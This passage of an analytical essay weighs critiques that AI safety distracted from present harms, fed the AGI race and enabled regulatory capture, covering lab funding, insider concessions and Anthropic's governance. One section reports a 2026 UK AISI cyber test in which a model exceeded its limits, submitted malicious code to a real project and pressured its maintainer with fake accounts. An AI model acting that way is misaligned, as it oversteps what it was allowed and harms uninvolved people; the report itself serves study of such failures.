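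Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking inflated claims about AI, had believed the distraction argument but later said publicly that he had been wrong. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi measured, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby governments, and did not think the second had occurred either. He said the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, despite their reluctance to work together. His concession carries more weight than Mowshowitz's agreement because he was giving up his own argument, but it is still one well-informed observer's judgement about American politics. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on legislation as the Zurich experiments measured the effect on opinion.

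Mowshowitz suspects that concern about present harms has diverted attention from extinction instead. He argued in 2025 that AI ethics had made the word "safety" so unwelcome to the American administration that officials stopped listening to warnings about extinction. He offered no more evidence for this than most critics had offered for the opposite claim.

### The charge of deliberate distraction

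By 2026 the critics were talking less about misguided donors and more about company executives. In May, Bender told the BBC that AI companies were "saying 'look over here'" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). The argument intensified in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, warned on television that humans might not be here in five years. Within days the heads of both companies and Elon Musk had joined calls for a slowdown in AI development.

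Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a column for The Intercept, that "talk of existential risk is a highly convenient way" to avoid AI's known harms. She found the timing suspicious because a bipartisan consensus was forming against those harms. Gebru made a similar argument on 1 October. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and she called the result regulatory capture.

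This differs from what she argued in 2022. The donors in the Wired essay believed in the apocalypse and funded research accordingly, whereas executives who talk about doom to sell products need not believe in it. Both descriptions could be true of different people, but evidence about one group is not evidence about the other. Lennard tries to avoid the problem of motive by saying that the talk is convenient whatever the executives think. That is true, but many sincere beliefs are also convenient, so the convenience doesn't show that the executives are insincere.

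Her own examples also count against the idea that the distraction is working. She mentions bans on AI in classrooms and mass opposition to data centres, both of which grew during years of warnings about extinction. The opposition might have been greater without the warnings, but neither she nor Gebru gives a reason to think so.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is harder to answer because his criticism doesn't depend on accusing anyone of bad faith. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismissed Coxon's scenario and argued that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made real harms worse. Yet he defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued Coxon's account of what people inside the two companies think. If employees say such things to each other and repeat them after leaving, marketing is at most part of the explanation.

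### How hypothetical is the danger?

The forum author concluded that the dispute about distraction was itself a distraction. The author argued that if the chance of extinction were minuscule, it would deserve no attention from governments, and if it were above 10% within a few decades, nearly everyone would want it near the top of the list. Gebru called the danger "hypothetical" in 2022, and two reports from late 2026 bear on that description. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the nonprofit evaluator METR that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR gauges a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. On its original plot, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every four months, and the November update found some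 abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. The other report concerns a July test in which the UK AI Security Institute set Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model exceeded the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).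 The institute says that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation and found that in its reasoning the model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They got similar results with models from other companies. So it is no longer hypothetical that a capable AI system may act against people in ways its operators never sanctioned, which is a premise of the case for existential risk. Extinction would take much more, including a system that could defeat every attempt to stop it, and its probability can't be inferred from one failed attack or a trend in the length of tasks. Gebru could also cite the incident in support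 of her own argument, since it involved an unreliable product and a software maintainer who had never agreed to take part in the test.

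## Did AI safety feed the AGI race and concentrate power? Replies and concessions, 2023 to 2026

People in the AI safety community have conceded much of the claim that AI safety fed the AGI race, and some of their evidence for it is better than Gebru's. She based her case on who had given money to which company.

### The money behind OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI received far less than the $1 billion its donors pledged. When it announced its founding in December 2015, it named Musk, Thiel and Altman among those donors, alongside Amazon Web Services and the Indian firm Infosys, and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the total in the next few years. In 2024, during a dispute with Musk, OpenAI said he had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, the year before GPT-3. *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*,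 Torres's article in Salon, put Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion by June 2024. So GPT-3, which Gebru blames for the race, came from a company that already relied on a large commercial investor.

Musk and Thiel are also doubtful examples of EA donors. Speaking at a conference does not make someone a member, and Musk called longtermism a close match for his philosophy only in 2022, seven years after he helped found OpenAI. Gebru left out a better example, Open Philanthropy. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board.

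Gebru's total of $704 million for Anthropic was right, but she got the date wrong. Tallinn led a $124 million round in 2021, putting in $25 million himself. The other $580 million came in April 2022, in a round led by Bankman-Fried, whose companies supplied about $500 million. That alone is about 70% of the total, so Gebru was correct that most of Anthropic's early money came from billionaires close to EA.

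This is no longer true. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), and the first $704 million is half of one percent of that. It then sold shares to the public on 19 November for a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Amazon was due to own 14.7% of it after the sale and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

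The early investors mattered more than the figure of half of one percent suggests, because a new company with no product needs its first few hundred million dollars more than its last. EA donors helped Anthropic get started, and technology companies and ordinary investors have since funded its growth.

Money may now start to flow the other way, from Anthropic to EA. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted that its share sale would bring EA many billions of dollars. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, expects much the same from the company's newly rich employees and suspects some of them of hiding their sympathy for EA. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief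 executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in EA's early days but now distances himself from it. How much the employees will give, and to which causes, is still uncertain.

### From donations to a race

The figures for two companies are correct, but they do not show that EA caused a race among many. Gebru does not tie EA money to Meta or Stability AI, whose models produced her most vivid examples of harm. By her own figures, Stability AI had raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which suggests that its investors expected large profits. Meta was already one of the richest companies in the world. Competition gave both companies a reason to build these models, whether or not they cared about the far future.

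EA would share responsibility indirectly for those products if people worried about AGI built GPT-3 because of that worry, and its success then drew in companies that weren't worried. That depends on the motives of OpenAI's researchers, which can't be determined from a list of donors. People who worked there, or knew those who did, are better placed to say.

### What insiders concede

Oliver Habryka and his LessWrong colleague Ben Pace wrote that the EA and rationality communities, along with ideas about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the passage in April 2023 in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. Habryka and Pace said they would feel better about a world without the three companies, though they were quite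 uncertain about this. They also thought their community had greatly changed how soon advanced AI would arrive.

Torres recounted much of the history in Salon. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit with Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they started DeepMind. Hassabis then went to Thiel's house to ask for money, and Thiel gave $1.85 million. Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded Tallinn of the danger, and Tallinn invested the next year. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

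This shows that people worried about AI were present at the start and, in DeepMind's case, partly shows that they mattered. It doesn't quite fit the Wired essay, though, because effective altruism was barely under way in 2010, and the credit or blame for DeepMind belongs mostly to Yudkowsky's circle and to Thiel. Altman was also partly mocking Yudkowsky. A community's admission that it changed history also flatters the community, so such admissions deserve a little less weight.

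Torres also suggests that without the "doomers" there would probably be no AGI race, which is much harder to believe. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, in 2017, and Gebru herself has said that the pioneers of deep learning worked for decades outside these circles. Companies selling search, advertising or office software had enough reason to scale up a method that kept improving. Torres's smaller claim, that DeepMind might not have started when it did, is more convincing.

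The most detailed concession is *What just happened?*, a LessWrong post by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. It argues that people hired to work on alignment did much to advance the frontier, until the distinction between alignment research and research that makes AI more capable had "lost most of its meaning". The part about OpenAI covers three main episodes.

Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in large part on the ground that alignment research needed stronger models. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he told her in 2019 that the company wanted a model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. This is the very model that Gebru says set off the race, and the post supplies what her essay lacked, a safety motive for building it. (Its author adds that Amodei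 seems also to have wanted to widen OpenAI's lead over China.)

Researchers led by Paul Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The theory behind this work was about how humans could supervise systems cleverer than themselves. In practice, the method made language models far more pleasant to use, and the author finds little in the resulting papers that someone interested only in capabilities would have done differently.

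In 2021 a team built WebGPT, which let a model look things up on the internet. One argument for calling this alignment work was that a model that could check facts would be more honest. Several researchers motivated by safety joined the team. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which someone who was on the team around that time described to the author as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Christiano disputes how much this mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. The author replies that OpenAI found human raters preferred the answers of a model trained with feedback to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The author believes the larger model had already been trained on good examples. OpenAI's announcement describes it only as "a 175B GPT‑3 model", and if it had no such training,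 the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback and so does not answer Christiano's objection. Either way, safety researchers worked on the product whose launch in November 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

One common argument that this was safe concerned an "overhang", a stock of unused potential. If computing power grows while nobody uses it for AI, a later breakthrough could put all of it to use at once, and capabilities would jump faster than anyone could prepare for. Some researchers concluded that it was better to make progress early and use up the potential gradually. The author objects that early progress usually leads to more progress later, because it attracts money and builds on itself. The overhang argument works only if some other input, such as the supply of chips, holds AI back. But people in the same community found reasons to speed up one input after another,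 including investment, algorithms and visas for AI researchers, which left fewer inputs that could hold it back.

This objection is strong, although it can't establish how fast AI would have advanced without them. The author doesn't claim that it can, and isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. The author concludes that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them to account. Gebru reached a similar conclusion about the same people from very different premises.

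Gebru's supporters cite these confessions, which rest on different premises from her own. Habryka and Pace regret the race because they think it may end in human extinction. Gebru calls that danger hypothetical and regrets the race because of the hateful text, the stereotyped images and the power it gives to a few companies. Cowen accepted the same history and congratulated the movements on their influence. All four can agree about who helped to start the race and still disagree about nearly everything that follows from it, including whether a slower, more cautious OpenAI would have been much better.

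### The case for safety-minded labs

The usual defence assumes that somebody will build AGI. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the company's position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, show rivals that precautions are practical, and speak to governments with knowledge of the technology. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who had once found EA's interest in AI off-putting, told AFP in an article republished by eNCA that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even now.

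*What just happened?* complicates this defence by showing that, in the years before ChatGPT, the "somebody else" whom safety researchers at one company feared was largely safety researchers at another. Each group was right that its rivals would go ahead without it, but their combined efforts made this so. The defence is stronger today, when Meta, Musk's company and several Chinese developers would carry on if Anthropic closed, but its supporters helped create the race it takes for granted.

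The defence also assumes that a careful company will stay careful while it competes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with bold stands taken at substantial cost and a relatively strong safety culture, though Mowshowitz still considers that culture inadequate. He was less impressed by the prospectus it filed with American regulators in October. By his reading, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, said it would lose to its rivals unless AI came to improve itself, and would "pace the frontier", its phrase for slowing down, only if the rest of the industry did. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which makes it hard to stop.

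A month later, Anthropic did unilaterally slow down a little. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of learning from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is more than the prospectus had led Mowshowitz to expect, and a real sacrifice for a company that had gone public eleven days earlier.

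The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. By this estimate, about 95% of the delay would be lost, which is roughly what one would expect if rivals keep training and the delayed company keeps doing research.

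The figure counts against the idea that a safety-minded lab at the front can set the pace. If one of the world's two or three strongest developers paused alone, the rest of us would gain only a few days. It could do more by persuading others to join, which is the stated purpose of pacing the frontier, but a model of one delay doesn't capture that. The figure also gives Anthropic some defense against Gebru. If a pause by one leading company makes so little difference, its everyday participation may not be adding much speed either, at least now. But a temporary pause is different from never having existed, and the estimate doesn't cover the years before 2022, when far fewer companies were trying and a few people could change much more.

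### Regulatory capture

Gebru's complaint in 2022 was also about power, and she renewed it on 1 October 2026, the day after her Right Livelihood Award was announced. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports that Gebru accused the heads of AI companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws". Two days earlier, President Trump had signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House with executives including Musk, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. A month later, Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, opened an interview with her by asking whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

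The signing ceremony fits her description of self-regulation quite well, but it fits less well with the idea that talk of extinction made self-regulation possible, because the administration had spent September attacking that talk. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign against EA by Trump's officials, with the Pentagon posting "Americanism, not effective altruism". Altman and Amodei had just issued loud warnings, and Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. His government resisted regulation because it feared losing ground to China and hurting the stock market. The companies may well have got the light rules that suit them, but the officials who gave them those rules thought the danger was exaggerated.

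Cowen predicted in 2023 that warnings of doom would lead the national security establishment to take control of AI, and he doubted that the people giving the warnings would like the result. The Pentagon's hostility bears out that doubt. But the warnings probably did not cause the Pentagon's interest in AI, since armed forces want powerful technology anyway.

A leaked bill that Anthropic drafted is better evidence for Gebru. In his October post on the company, Mowshowitz judged the bill stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, the proposal it was based on, and weaker in others. But it would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. That is a serious criticism from someone who wants strict rules because he fears extinction. Replacing tougher state laws with a federal one is a standard way for an industry to reduce its obligations, even if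 the company that drafted the bill sincerely wants some of its provisions.

In practice, Anthropic has responded to the concern about self-policing by letting outsiders examine its work. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff access close to that of an employee. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This is more scrutiny than most companies accept, but Anthropic chose it. A court or a regulator with legal powers would not need the company's agreement, which is essentially Gebru's point about existing law.

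Control of Anthropic is unusually concentrated. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust of people with no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects the company's mission from investors who want quicker profits, but it also lets seven people whom the public did not choose make decisions that may affect everyone. Gebru objected in 2022 to donors deciding what a field should study. At Anthropic, the founders have more say than the investors, but the number of people deciding is no larger.

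### Can effective altruists oppose the companies?

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, made a charge similar to Gebru's, but out of the opposite fear, that AI might displace humanity. Writing on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he argued that effective altruists had become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead.

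There is plenty of evidence that the AI safety community and the AI industry are close. Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Carlsmith, who had led research on the dangers of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design Claude's character. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), published in First Monday, describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions sustain a single community whose members then spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. Gebru had pointed to the same career advice and prizes in 2022.

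Shared staff and marriages make a conflict of interest likely, but they don't show whether it changes what people do. *What just happened?* is more useful on that question. It describes a community that hardly criticised AGI companies until recently, and its author admits voting down another member's post on the subject, apparently for fear of alienating OpenAI. The author now finds this horrifying.

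Williams seems to have had no public reply from EA or Anthropic by early December. Ten days before his article, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had answered critics in general. He told AFP, in an article that eNCA republished, that it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, and that global health and development had for many years received much more of its money. This fairly corrects people who think EA is only about AI, but a movement can spend most of its money on malaria and still have many of its AI specialists employed by the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the EA charity Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader. Without one, nobody can commit effective altruists to opposing Anthropic or order them to keep quiet about it.
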